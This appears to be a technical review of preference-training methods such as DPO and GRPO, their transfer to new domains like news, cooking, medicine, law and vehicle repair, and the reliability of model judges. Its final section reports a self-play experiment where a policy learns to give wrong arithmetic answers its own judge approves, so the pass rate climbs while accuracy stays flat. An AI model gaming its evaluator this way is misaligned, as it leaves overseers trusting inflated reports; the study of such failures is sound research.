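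The main test moves from summarising Reddit posts to summarising CNN and Daily Mail articles, which are about two and a half times as long. The second moves from questions on the Reddit forum AskEngineers to questions on AskCulinary, a cooking forum. The third moves from prompts about cybercrime to prompts about violence and physical harm.

The Sheffield researchers trained the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They compared supervised fine-tuning with PPO, GRPO, DPO and two other offline methods, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation). KTO trains on single answers marked as good or bad. ORPO adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and needs no reference model.

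For summaries and forum questions, GPT-5-nano compared each model's answer with a human-written reference answer, with the two shown in random order. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5-nano preferred the model's answer.

### A teacher's answer against the reference answer

To train in the new domain without preference labels, the researchers created synthetic pairs. A stronger teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote three answers to each prompt. Each became the winner of a pair, with the dataset's reference answer as the loser. SPIN, by contrast, always treats the reference answer as the winner.

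This is a single pass, not the full self-play loop. In the offline runs, no judge ranks the policy's own answers, and there is no second round with fresh samples. The experiment tests whether supervision without preference labels helps in a new domain, which is only part of the loop's task. The pairs also need a reference answer for every prompt, so a domain with only prompts couldn't supply the losing answers.

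The PPO and GRPO runs resemble the loop more closely because the researchers trained a reward model on the synthetic pairs and used it to score the policy's own answers to prompts from the new domain.

Always labelling the teacher's answer as the better one is a crude rule, so the researchers had GPT-5-nano check 200 pairs. It chose the teacher's answer over the reference in 96.5% of news pairs and 97.5% of cooking pairs. But GPT-5-nano was also the final evaluator, and the final test also compared answers with references, so the synthetic pairs train the policy for almost exactly what the test measures.

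### News summaries

*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2023) reports an earlier test of the same move from Reddit to news, with no training on news. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to the human ones 61% of the time on Reddit posts and 36% of the time on news articles. For the PPO policy, the rate fell from 57% to 26%.

The Sheffield results show a similar drop for Llama. The table gives win rates in per cent.

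| Fine-tuning data | Preference data | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.97 | 15.96 | 41.78 | 39.14 |
| Reddit | None | 59.57 | 36.07 | 43.09 | 39.04 |
| Reddit | Reddit, DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 40.74 | 41.70 |
| Reddit and news | Reddit, DPO | 87.72 | 68.50 | 87.78 | 66.90 |
| Teacher's news summaries | None | 95.70 | 83.37 | 75.16 | 70.54 |
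| Teacher's news summaries | Synthetic news pairs, DPO | 95.79 | 78.50 | 80.16 | 72.26 |

Llama trained with DPO on human preferences from Reddit scored 89.87% on Reddit posts but only 58.09% on news. Synthetic news pairs raised the news score to 78.50%.

The preference step, DPO, helped little in the synthetic runs. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's summaries had already brought Llama to 83.37% on news, and DPO then lowered this by almost five points. For OLMo, DPO added less than two points. Nearly all of the benefit came from imitating the teacher, and the models seem to have learned very little from the rejected reference summaries.

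OLMo's other results are harder to interpret. DPO on Reddit preferences left its scores about the same, even on Reddit posts. Adding news summaries to the fine-tuning stage raised its Reddit score by 47 points. It is not obvious why news summaries would help that much with Reddit posts, so I would not rely heavily on any single OLMo figure.

Llama models trained on Reddit preferences with DPO and GRPO scored almost the same on news, 58.09% and 58.78%, and PPO scored 59.69%. The researchers also report the gap between each model's scores in the two domains, and conclude from it that offline methods transfer poorly. The gap was 31.78 points with DPO and 3.79 with GRPO, mainly because DPO did so much better on Reddit. For someone who cares only about the new domain, the news scores are the better comparison.

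A judge's high score in the old domain can be misleading, just as a policy's can. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) finds that reward models trained on a weaker model's labels can do well on held-out data from their own dataset but fail on other preference datasets.

### Domain relevance and teacher quality

Unlike the human Reddit pairs, the synthetic pairs are about news, and their winning answers come from a much stronger model. Either difference could explain the improvement.

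To separate the two, the researchers also built synthetic pairs from Reddit posts, with the same teacher and the same rule. These are the news win rates after DPO on each set of pairs, for Llama:

| Training pairs | Source of the winning answers | News win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, human preferences | People | 58.09 |
| Reddit, synthetic | 70B teacher | 62.88 |
| News, synthetic | 70B teacher | 78.50 |

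Switching to the teacher's answers while staying on Reddit added 4.8 points, and then replacing the Reddit posts with news articles added another 15.6. Even with a strong teacher, about three quarters of the gain therefore depends on having training examples from the new domain.

The split would look different if the steps came in the other order. Llama scored 54.90% after supervised fine-tuning on the human news summaries and 83.37% after fine-tuning on the teacher's, a difference of 28 points. The teacher's summaries seem to help a lot, but mostly for the kind of text they summarise.

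Even those 28 points need careful interpretation. A model that imitated the human summaries perfectly would win about half of its comparisons with them, so 54.90% is roughly what imitation should give. The rest reflects GPT-5-nano's preference for the teacher's summaries over the human ones. Length may partly explain that preference, since the win rates are not corrected for length and, in three examples from the paper, the model trained on synthetic pairs writes summaries more than twice as long as the human ones.

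Transfer was also much easier from news articles to Reddit posts than the reverse. The synthetic news pairs raised Llama's score on Reddit posts to 95.79%, higher than the human Reddit preferences did. A model that has learned to summarise long articles may have little trouble with short posts.

A small amount of data from the new domain was enough. With a tenth of the synthetic news data, DPO's news score fell only from 78.50% to 77.08%. The other three offline methods did slightly better than with the full set:

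| | Full synthetic set (%) | One tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.37 | 83.68 |
| DPO | 78.50 | 77.08 |
| KTO | 83.01 | 84.38 |
| ORPO | 82.38 | 82.58 |

A tenth of this dataset is still nearly 29,000 articles, so the result doesn't show that a few hundred would be enough. But it is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that 1,000 prompts per language gave most of the gain seen with 3,000. The model probably needs relatively few examples to learn the teacher's format, so further examples add little.

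Where no strong teacher exists but the new domain has example answers, the mixed fine-tuning in the first table is an alternative. With it, Llama reached 68.50% on news using preference labels only from Reddit. The order of training also matters. Fine-tuning on news first and Reddit second gave 56.40% on news, while the opposite order gave 35.22%, surprisingly far below the 54.90% from fine-tuning on news alone. The researchers suggest that the late change of domain damaged the summarising skills Llama had learned on Reddit.

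### The loss of variety

The synthetic pairs made the model's summaries much more alike. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 articles and measured their semantic diversity, which is one minus the average cosine similarity (the measure S-SPPO uses) between summaries of the same article. It is zero if all the summaries of an article mean the same thing.

The table compares news win rates (in per cent) and semantic diversity for Llama.

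| | Reddit data: win rate | Reddit data: diversity | Synthetic news data: win rate | Synthetic news data: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 36.07 | 0.46 | 83.37 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 58.09 | 0.24 | 78.50 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 51.10 | 0.41 | 83.01 | 0.07 |
| ORPO | 35.30 | 0.32 | 82.38 | 0.08 |
| PPO | 59.69 | 0.21 | 61.42 | 0.22 |
| GRPO | 58.78 | 0.35 | 80.19 | 0.25 |

With synthetic data, every offline method scored 0.07 or 0.08, compared with 0.46 for supervised fine-tuning on Reddit alone. The drop occurred during fine-tuning, before any preference training. Fine-tuning on the human news summaries gave 0.30, so the main cause of the drop is the teacher's writing rather than the news articles.

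GRPO, which samples from the current policy, reached a diversity of 0.25 with a win rate slightly higher than DPO's. It started from the fine-tuned model and more than tripled that model's diversity, though its win rate was three points lower. This is the most encouraging result here for the self-play loop, which also trains on the policy's own answers. PPO gained almost as much diversity but lost 22 points in win rate, so some of its extra diversity probably comes from worse summaries. Sampling from the policy also doesn't guarantee diversity, since PPO had the lowest diversity of all on Reddit data.

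Summaries of different articles also shared similar wording. The researchers describe a template that states what the article discusses, then what the author argues or advises, and finally what else the article recommends. Llama used it for pieces about food fads, a Greek island and football refereeing. About 10% of the summaries from the model trained on synthetic pairs follow this template, compared with 0.2% of the human ones.

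For news summaries, this loss of variety may be acceptable. Two summaries of the same article should agree on the facts, and the researchers found fewer contradictions between samples after training on synthetic data. They recommend the method for tasks where reliability matters most, and mixed fine-tuning or online reinforcement learning where users want variety.

Low diversity would be a bigger problem if the model then entered a self-play loop, because the judge needs answers that differ. A diversity of 0.07 means an average similarity of 0.93, at which S-SPPO would cut each training target to about 7% of its usual size. Plain SPPO or DPO would keep training at full strength on differences that may be meaningless.

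### Why a student becomes as uniform as its teacher

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, explain why copying one teacher narrows a model's output. They measure how alike a distribution's answers are by drawing two answers to the same prompt and averaging their similarity $k$, which lies between 0 and 1:

$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[k(y,y')\big]$$

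If $p$ is the source of the training answers and $q$ is the trained model, they prove that

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The closer a student model is to its teacher, the closer the variety of its answers must be to the teacher's. If the teacher's answers have an average similarity to one another of 0.93, the answers of a student within a KL divergence of 0.01 of the teacher must have an average similarity of at least 0.83.

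The bound is useless for long answers, because KL divergence adds up over tokens. A divergence of 0.01 per token comes to 1 over a 100-token summary, and the bound then allows any level of variety. The experiments are more informative. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large surveys. Three of the models began with answers that coincided 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's, and with enough data all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models began with more variety than people and others with less, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level.

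Supervised fine-tuning should therefore make a model's summaries about as varied as the ones it was trained on, so a model trained on many people's summaries should be more varied than one trained on a single teacher's. The Sheffield team sampled its teacher at a temperature of 0.7, which favours the teacher's most likely wordings and so narrows the training data further.

More teachers might help, but the evidence is mixed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity through OLMo 3, whose developers release a model after each stage of training. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two teachers, and the Instruct version from a broader set of sources. The table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity, averaged over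 15 tasks, including CNN/Daily Mail summaries.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Karouzos and colleagues advise against using only one or two teachers when variety matters. Yet the Instruct model, whose data came from broader sources, ended up slightly less varied than Think because DPO removed much of the variety that fine-tuning had preserved. They acknowledge that broader data may only delay the loss. The comparison is also imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning began from the Think model.

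The loss makes repeated sampling less useful. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, taking the most common answer from 16 samples raised the pretrained model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. Most of that difference is harmless, because Think already solved 93% of the problems with one sample. But on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions, the most common answer was less accurate than a single sample for every model, because drawing more samples just repeats a mistake that the model usually makes.

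Some loss of variety is the removal of errors. Karouzos and colleagues compared the diversity of all answers with that of correct answers alone. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the lost diversity on HumanEval, a programming test, but 83% on IFEval, the test of following precise instructions. The same comparison is worth making in a new domain before deciding that a fall in diversity is a problem.

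### Safety prompts

The safety test uses a dataset of harmful requests with human preference labels. For the synthetic pairs, the researchers told the teacher to refuse the harmful part of a request, acknowledge any legitimate need behind it and suggest a safe alternative. An OpenAI moderation model then checked the trained models' answers.

With OLMo, supervised fine-tuning made the answers safer, but DPO undid the improvement. Likelihood displacement may be the reason, as in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment. If the dataset's reference answer was also a refusal, both answers in a synthetic pair would have been refusals, and such similar pairs are the most prone to likelihood displacement. Whatever the cause, testing a model after each stage makes sense, since a later stage can undo an earlier one's gains.

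### Cooking answers in an engineer's style

In the cooking test, changing the subject at first seemed to matter little. Pretrained Llama had a win rate of 61.37% on cooking questions, and 61.45% after fine-tuning and DPO on engineering data. Its scores on engineering questions were similar. The researchers suggest that clear, direct answers are helpful on any subject.

But when they read the answers, they found that models trained on engineering data often answered cooking questions in terms of heat and fat. One user asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. The model trained on engineering preferences gave an answer about fat running off the pan, smoke and the risk of fire, while the answer from a model that had also trained on cooking answers was about stock, herbs and gravy. GPT-5-nano often marked the engineering-style answers as helpful.

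The turkey example is weaker than it looks, because the user had asked whether the vegetables keep dripping fat from smoking. A culinary tone also doesn't make an answer right. Another model, fine-tuned only on cooking answers before DPO, sounded more like a chef but gave muddled advice, telling the user to leave the vegetables in the oven because they would burn to a crisp.

The researchers then replaced the judge's general instructions, which were only to pick the more helpful answer, with domain-aware ones. They told GPT-5-nano to act as a culinary critic and consider whether the information was accurate and useful, and whether the answer suited the forum by using ordinary kitchen terms and avoiding engineering jargon. With these instructions, the judge caught the answers in the wrong style that it had missed under the general instructions.

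This result is partly expected, since the new instructions named the fault that the researchers had noticed. Still, the same model could recognise the wrong style once it was told what to look for, so the general judge's failure was not due to a lack of ability. In a new domain, a few sentences from someone who knows its standards may improve a prompted judge without any new preference labels. A reward model such as PairRM doesn't take such instructions, so correcting it would require more training.

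A check with human raters doesn't settle how good the general judge, GPT-5-nano, was. Five volunteers, three for each forum, compared 60 pairs of answers per forum. Excluding ties, individual volunteers agreed with the judge on 62–78% of engineering pairs and 62–80% of cooking pairs. They agreed with one another on 69% and 77%, so the judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. But the volunteers didn't need to know anything about cooking and, like the judge, were asked only which answer was more helpful, so they could easily have missed the same faults as the judge.

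The researchers acknowledge that they did not run a large human evaluation. They also tested only English, models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and transfer in one direction between each pair of domains. Their method depends on a stronger teacher, and they warn that its errors and biases pass to the student, which may imitate the style of a field without getting the facts right.

General-purpose judges are common even in high-stakes fields such as healthcare. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 43 of 49 studies used judges with no medical specialisation.

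## Medicine, law and vehicle repair

Mistakes in medicine or law can be harder to notice than an engineer's vocabulary in a cooking answer, because a wrong answer can have exactly the right style and only an expert may see the error. In *LegalDrill*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe small models that write fluent, lawyer-like arguments but misread a statutory term or skip a step. A judge model trained on general conversations may well rate such an answer above a correct but plainer one.

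The obvious way to measure this risk is to run SPPO or iterative DPO in a specialist field with a frozen general judge, then have experts evaluate the answers. Such studies seem rare. *ReMedi* (2026) comes fairly close. Its iterative version trains a clinical prediction model in repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO on the model's own reasoning, restarting from the base model each round. But it fine-tunes on reasoning that reaches the correct answer, so it needs cases with known answers. Other studies test smaller parts of the question.

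### Stretching a thousand medical labels

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, start from a small set of labelled comparisons and add existing answers that nobody has compared with anything. Their method, SSPO, is unrelated to SPPO despite the name. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

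SSPO then looks for the threshold that best separates the scores of labelled winners from those of labelled losers. It treats each unpaired answer as a winner if it scores above the threshold and as a loser if it scores below. Training relies on the labelled pairs at first and gradually gives the unpaired answers more weight. It takes a single run and uses no fresh samples.

A theorem shows that if the average scores of labelled winners and losers are far enough apart, a single threshold probably separates all the winners from all the losers. With 1,093 pairs and scores equally spread in both groups, a 95% guarantee requires a very large gap, about nine standard deviations. The same threshold applies to every prompt, so a good answer to an unusual question may count as a loser because its wording is improbable.

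For the medical test, Lee and colleagues used 1,093 or 10,935 labelled pairs from UltraMedical-Preference, a dataset of compared answers to medical questions, plus 20,479 unpaired medical answers. They trained two medical models, one based on Mistral-7B and one on Llama-3-8B, and compared SSPO with SPA and SSRM, two methods that use a model to label new data.

*Spread Preference Annotation* (SPA; Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is much closer to the self-play loop. It first trained a Mistral-7B model with DPO on 2,000 labelled UltraFeedback pairs. Then, over three rounds, the policy generated two answers to each new prompt and ranked them by its implicit reward. As in Yang and colleagues' cross-lingual method, the reference model for that reward was always the model before preference training. Training also softened the policy's least confident labels.

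SPA raised the length-controlled win rate from 7.58% to 15.39% and did better than iterative DPO with either PairRM or a prompted language model as judge. Kim and colleagues describe the 2,000 labels as human, although they come from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 graded.

SSRM improves the judge instead of the policy. In He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, the judge labels new pairs, keeps the labels to which it gives a probability of at least 80%, and retrains on them together with any original labels. Three passes changed PairRM's accuracy on RewardBench as follows, with no new labels from people:

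| | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 90.2 | 53.3 | 39.8 | 48.8 |
| After three passes | 91.5 | 43.0 | 88.9 | 57.1 |

The judge improved greatly on safety, but on difficult chat pairs it ended up less accurate than random guessing. A confidence filter removes low-confidence labels but keeps wrong labels that have high confidence. If a judge strongly prefers fluent prose, SSRM will therefore train it further on that preference.

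In the medical experiment, SPA did better than SSRM with both label budgets. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for the Llama-based model, in per cent:

| | 1,093 labelled pairs | 10,935 labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| SSRM | 3.9 | 12.9 |
| SPA | 4.3 | 15.7 |

Lee and colleagues report that SSPO beat all of these. But for the Mistral-based model with 1,093 pairs, plain DPO came first with 8.7%, ahead of SPA (6.7%) and SSRM (6.0%).

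These figures show only how medical training affected ordinary conversation, not the quality of the models' medical answers. GPT-4 Turbo was the evaluator, and no clinician took part. The paper praises the structure of one example in which the SSPO model recommends "adrenaline outlets" for stress, including adventurous pursuits, advice that a doctor might question.

The pseudo-labels may also matter less than the paper suggests. With 1% of UltraFeedback's labels, a general Mistral model reached 26.7% with SSPO and 18.2% with SPA. But it reached 26.5% with DPO combined with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same unpaired answers. With 10% of the labels, this combination reached 29.5% and SSPO reached 30.0%. Imitating good answers therefore explains nearly all of SSPO's lead over SPA, much as imitating the teacher explained most of the gain in news summaries.

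### Training pairs from legal mistakes

LegalDrill uses a small model's errors to decide what to train it on. The student is a Qwen3 model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, and the teacher is either a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model or GPT-4o. A round has five steps:

1. The student answers legal questions and writes out its reasoning.
2. The teacher model, prompted with a list of common legal mistakes, diagnoses each error. It writes a general instruction for reproducing the error, such as ignoring the time frame when calculating a limitation period.
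3. The teacher follows such an instruction to write a flawed answer to a question, then writes a corrected one.
4. The student assesses whether each answer is correct. Only pairs in which it favours the flawed answer by a set margin remain.
5. The student trains on these pairs with DPO. In the first round, supervised fine-tuning on the corrected answers comes before DPO.

The preferences come entirely from the teacher, which writes both answers in every pair. The pairs are therefore off-policy, although the flawed answers imitate the student's own errors. Li and colleagues ran up to four rounds and found that the first two produced most of the improvement.

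The models were tested on yes/no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, and on two private sets of financial documents. A program checked the final answers against a key, and Qwen3-8B checked the reasoning for errors. No lawyers evaluated the answers. The table gives percentages for the 1.7-billion-parameter student with the Qwen3 teacher.

| | Correct answers, before | Correct answers, after | Reasoning accepted, before | Reasoning accepted, after |
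|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer QA | 79 | 96 | 70 | 89 |
| Contracts QA | 87 | 93 | 81 | 83 |
| Sara Entailment | 66 | 73 | 37 | 42 |
| Privacy Policy Entailment | 47 | 85 | 30 | 59 |

The gains are impressive for such a small model. On the privacy task, however, at least 26% of the trained model's answers were correct but came with reasoning that the checker, Qwen3-8B, rejected. Some of those rejections may be mistaken, because Qwen3-8B is a fairly small general model.

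The filter in step 4 can raise the share of wrong labels, because it keeps the pairs on which student and teacher disagree, including those where the student is right. Suppose the teacher marks the wrong answer as the winner in 5% of pairs, and the student identifies the better answer 80% of the time. Out of 100 pairs, the filter keeps 19 with the right label and 4 with the wrong one, so the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 17%. Li and colleagues found that 1,000 to 2,000 pairs were usually enough, so a lawyer could check a good part of them.

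### UltraFeedback for an automotive model

In *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation*, Kumar, Amin and colleagues (2025) at Hitachi built DiagnosticSLM, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for diagnosing and repairing vehicle faults. They pretrained it further on 206 million tokens of automotive text, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of automotive and general instructions. For the final preference stage, they took a simpler approach and ran DPO on UltraFeedback.

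The DPO stage was a single offline pass over general preference data, with answers from other models. The main test was a set of 876 multiple-choice questions with a fixed answer key, taken from commercial practice material for mechanics' certification exams. The table shows the results for each combination of stages.

| Training of the base model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 30.71 |
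| Automotive text, general fine-tuning | 37.79 |
| Automotive and general fine-tuning | 38.24 |
| Automotive text, automotive and general fine-tuning | 44.41 |
| The same, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 45.32 |

DPO added 0.91 points, or eight questions out of 876, which could easily be chance. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the gain underscores the value of preference alignment. DPO took 144 GPU-hours, nearly half of the training time, compared with 118 for the extra pretraining and 47 for the fine-tuning. All three stages together took far less compute than the 5,400 GPU-hours a larger model needed to expand and clean the automotive text.

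Multiple-choice questions are a poor test of preference training. DPO might have made the model's written advice clearer without changing its knowledge, but the ablation doesn't measure clarity, and no mechanics compared answers from before and after DPO. Kumar and colleagues plan to repeat the DPO stage with automotive preferences. On this evidence, a team with a limited budget should spend it on domain text and worked examples first.

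### What the fertility doctors preferred

In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter medical model to diagnose the causes of infertility and plan treatment, using 8,201 patient records from one Chinese hospital. They asked experts to evaluate its answers.

The study used far more expert data than is available in a cold start. The correct diagnosis and treatment for every patient came from doctors' recorded decisions. A language model wrote the accompanying reasoning, guided by six example cases prepared by two senior physicians. Liu and colleagues used these answers for supervised fine-tuning, then trained separate versions with DPO and GRPO on 1,678 selected cases, including 50 from two especially difficult treatment categories.

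DPO always treated the recorded answer as preferred and the fine-tuned model's own answer as rejected, as in one round of SPIN. GRPO sampled from the current policy and used a rule-based reward. The reward scored the type of infertility, the treatment, the drug protocol for stimulating the ovaries, and the starting dose, but not the reasoning. A dose within 25 units of the recorded one earned full credit, and one within 50 units earned half.

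Physicians in reproductive medicine then compared answers to 100 cases from the fine-tuned model, the GRPO model and the original doctor, without knowing which was which. They did not see the DPO model's answers. All figures are percentages.

| | Average accuracy on three decisions | At least one correct diagnosis | All diagnoses correct | Physicians' first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.69 | 87.45 | 16.08 | 51.2 |
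| DPO | 76.04 | 41.29 | 4.63 | – |
| GRPO | 77.14 | 89.40 | 20.32 | 26.2 |
| Original doctor | – | – | – | 22.7 |

GRPO scored best in the automatic evaluation, but the physicians chose the fine-tuned model about twice as often. They rated the fine-tuned model's reasoning at 4.17 out of 5, compared with 4.08 for GRPO, and the feasibility of its treatment plans at 4.21, compared with 4.09. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which did not depend on whether the model's explanations were sound. An exact-match reward also penalises reasonable alternatives, such as when several drug protocols can suit the same patient.

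The physicians chose the original doctors' plans least often, yet those plans were the reference answers for both training and the automatic test. A model could therefore match the reference answers more closely without giving answers the physicians would prefer.

Expert preferences have limits too. The fine-tuned model hallucinated slightly more often than the GRPO model (18.6% versus 15.0%), and its persuasive explanations may have impressed the physicians as they might a general judge. The study covers one hospital and doesn't measure whether any of the proposed treatments would have worked.

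DPO's collapse on diagnosis points to a risk in labelling answers by origin. In 300 of the 1,678 cases, the fine-tuned model had chosen the recorded treatment and drug protocol, but its answer was still labelled the loser. Liu and colleagues think that long stretches of identical text diluted the training signal. Likelihood displacement is another plausible cause.

### Replacing the missing labels

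If a domain has questions with known answers, a program can label the preference pairs. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) samples several diagnoses of each case from the current policy and labels those that match the known diagnosis as winners and the rest as losers. Fluent prose can't influence this check, but a correct diagnosis wins whether it came from careful reasoning or a lucky guess.

Scoring rules can also include choices that experts ought to make. *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (2025) scores each step of a diagnosis by whether it leads to the correct final answer and how often the model asks physicians for help. Between equally correct answers, the method prefers the one reached with less help. It turned 2,000 cases into 23,608 training examples. This preference rewards a model for not consulting a doctor, which a hospital might not want.

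Open-ended answers need something richer than an answer key, such as a reference document. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) trains a model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4o lists the factual claims in each conversation once, in advance, then lists the claims in every note that the policy writes. The reward is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the note's claims that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference claims that are in the note):

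$$F_1=\frac{2\,PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference has 20 claims and a note has 16, of which 12 match, then $P=0.75$, $R=0.60$ and $F_1=0.67$. Inventing facts lowers precision and leaving them out lowers recall, so neither extra length nor elegant wording raises the score by itself. However, every claim has the same weight, so omitting a drug allergy lowers the score no more than omitting a trivial detail.

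Comparing words instead of claims takes less work but is riskier, because "fracture" and "no fracture" overlap almost completely. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026; not the group behind SPA) tested this approach and eight other versions of DPO in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*. A model wrote 20 answers about a medical image, and the answers that shared the most and the fewest words with a reference formed a pair. One model's accuracy on questions about images rose from 49.1% to 52.7%, slightly above the 51.9% from supervised fine-tuning. The other model's accuracy rose only from 38.7% to 39.0%, while fine-tuning raised it to 41.0%.

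A manual error analysis was more useful. It showed that most mistakes came from misreading the image, and it grouped the common misreadings into four types. Training pairs built to counter these misreadings raised the second model's accuracy by 6.9 points. As in LegalDrill, diagnosing the errors first made the training pairs more relevant, and experts can diagnose errors without labelling every pair.

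When there is no reference answer, a search system could retrieve a treatment guideline, statute or repair manual for the judge to consult. Checking an answer against the right page is easier than judging it from memory, but an outdated or irrelevant page would produce wrong labels. If a problem has a definite solution, the judge can also solve it before grading.

A rubric is another way to reuse a small amount of expert time. An expert writes down what a good answer must contain and which errors are unacceptable, and a model applies these criteria to every answer. The culinary critic's instructions in the cooking test were a simple example. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) uses a reward model with three criteria:

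- clinical accuracy and completeness
- clarity and concision
- organisation and logical coherence

Two of these mostly concern presentation, so adding up the scores could give a well-written but wrong answer a respectable total. A safer rubric would give no credit for presentation unless the answer passed the clinical checks.

Experts can also correct the judge directly. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a judge for psychiatric consultations produces five candidate ratings, each with an explanation. When its confidence is low, a clinician picks the best of the five, and the judge trains on that choice with DPO. This reserves the clinician's time for doubtful cases, but the judge can also be wrong when its confidence is high, so the clinician should spend some of that time checking a random sample of high-confidence ratings.

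## A judge that approves wrong answers

A judge's confident mistakes do more damage inside a training loop than outside one, because the policy can learn to give the answers that the judge wrongly approves. Zhou measured how much this can happen in school arithmetic. Every problem has one correct answer, so a program can count the judge's mistakes, although arithmetic is hardly a new domain for a current model.

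### An answer key hidden from the judge

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model served as both policy and judge. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions from GSM8K and then graded them without a reference answer. A score of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as approval. Zhou paired approved answers with rejected answers to the same question and trained the model on the pairs with DPO.

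Zhou compared the policy's final answers with the dataset's answer key to find out how many approved answers were right. The key never appeared in a prompt or influenced training, so neither the policy nor the judge could adapt to it. The audit covered GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, which were separate from the training questions.

Zhou deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by turning off its reasoning mode and requiring a short answer in a fixed format. The same model solved 93% of the problems when used as an independent checker.

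Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate (the share of answers it approved) rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. Anyone who saw only the judge's verdicts would have concluded that the model had become very good at arithmetic. In longer, five-round runs, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy remained flat.

### How the judge's errors add up

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge approves, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it approves. The pass rate $p$ is the sum of the two kinds of approval:

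$$p=a\,t+(1-a)\,f$$

Before training, $a$ was 0.209, $t$ was 0.964 and $f$ was 0.651. The formula gives $0.209\times0.964+0.791\times0.651=0.716$, which matches the measured pass rate. Subtracting the accuracy from both sides gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

$$p-a=(1-a)\,f-a\,(1-t)$$

The gap grows with approved wrong answers and shrinks with rejected correct ones, and at the start it was $0.515-0.008=0.507$. Training hardly changed $a$ or $t$, so nearly all of the later growth came from $f$, which reached 0.906 in the mildest of the three runs.

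The two kinds of error can also cancel, so a small gap between pass rate and true accuracy doesn't prove that a judge is good. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested models as judges of numerical answers about perovskite solar cells, without an answer key. Claude Opus rejected 30.7% of the correct answers and approved 11.1% of the wrong ones. These figures imply a true accuracy of about 20%, close to its pass rate of 23.0%. Two open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters approved 46% and 58% of the wrong answers, and their pass rates were 48% and 62%, far above the true accuracy even without self-play.

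Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, propose measuring a judge's usefulness more directly by its verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers it approves minus the accuracy of all answers. By this measure, Zhou's judge helped little even before training, when 28% of the answers it approved were correct, a gain of seven points over the policy's accuracy. After training, the gain was about one point.

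The same figures help explain why the policy learned so little arithmetic from the loop. At the start, 72% of approved answers and 97% of rejected answers were wrong. If answers to the same question were independent, about 70% of the preference pairs would contain two wrong answers. From such a pair, the policy can learn only which mistakes the judge approves and which it rejects.

### Why weak models are the most exposed

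A judge can't approve more than all of the wrong answers, so $f$ is at most one. The second term of the gap can only reduce it. Therefore

$$p-a\le 1-a$$

This bound holds for any judge because no pass rate can exceed one, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. Accuracy stayed near its starting value while the gap grew almost to its limit, a result that could have turned out differently. The table compares four settings.

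| | Starting accuracy | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | – |

With reasoning, the gap was only about 0.09. The judge still approved more than half of the wrong answers, but there were few of them to approve. (This setting used a variant of GSM8K and a single run.)

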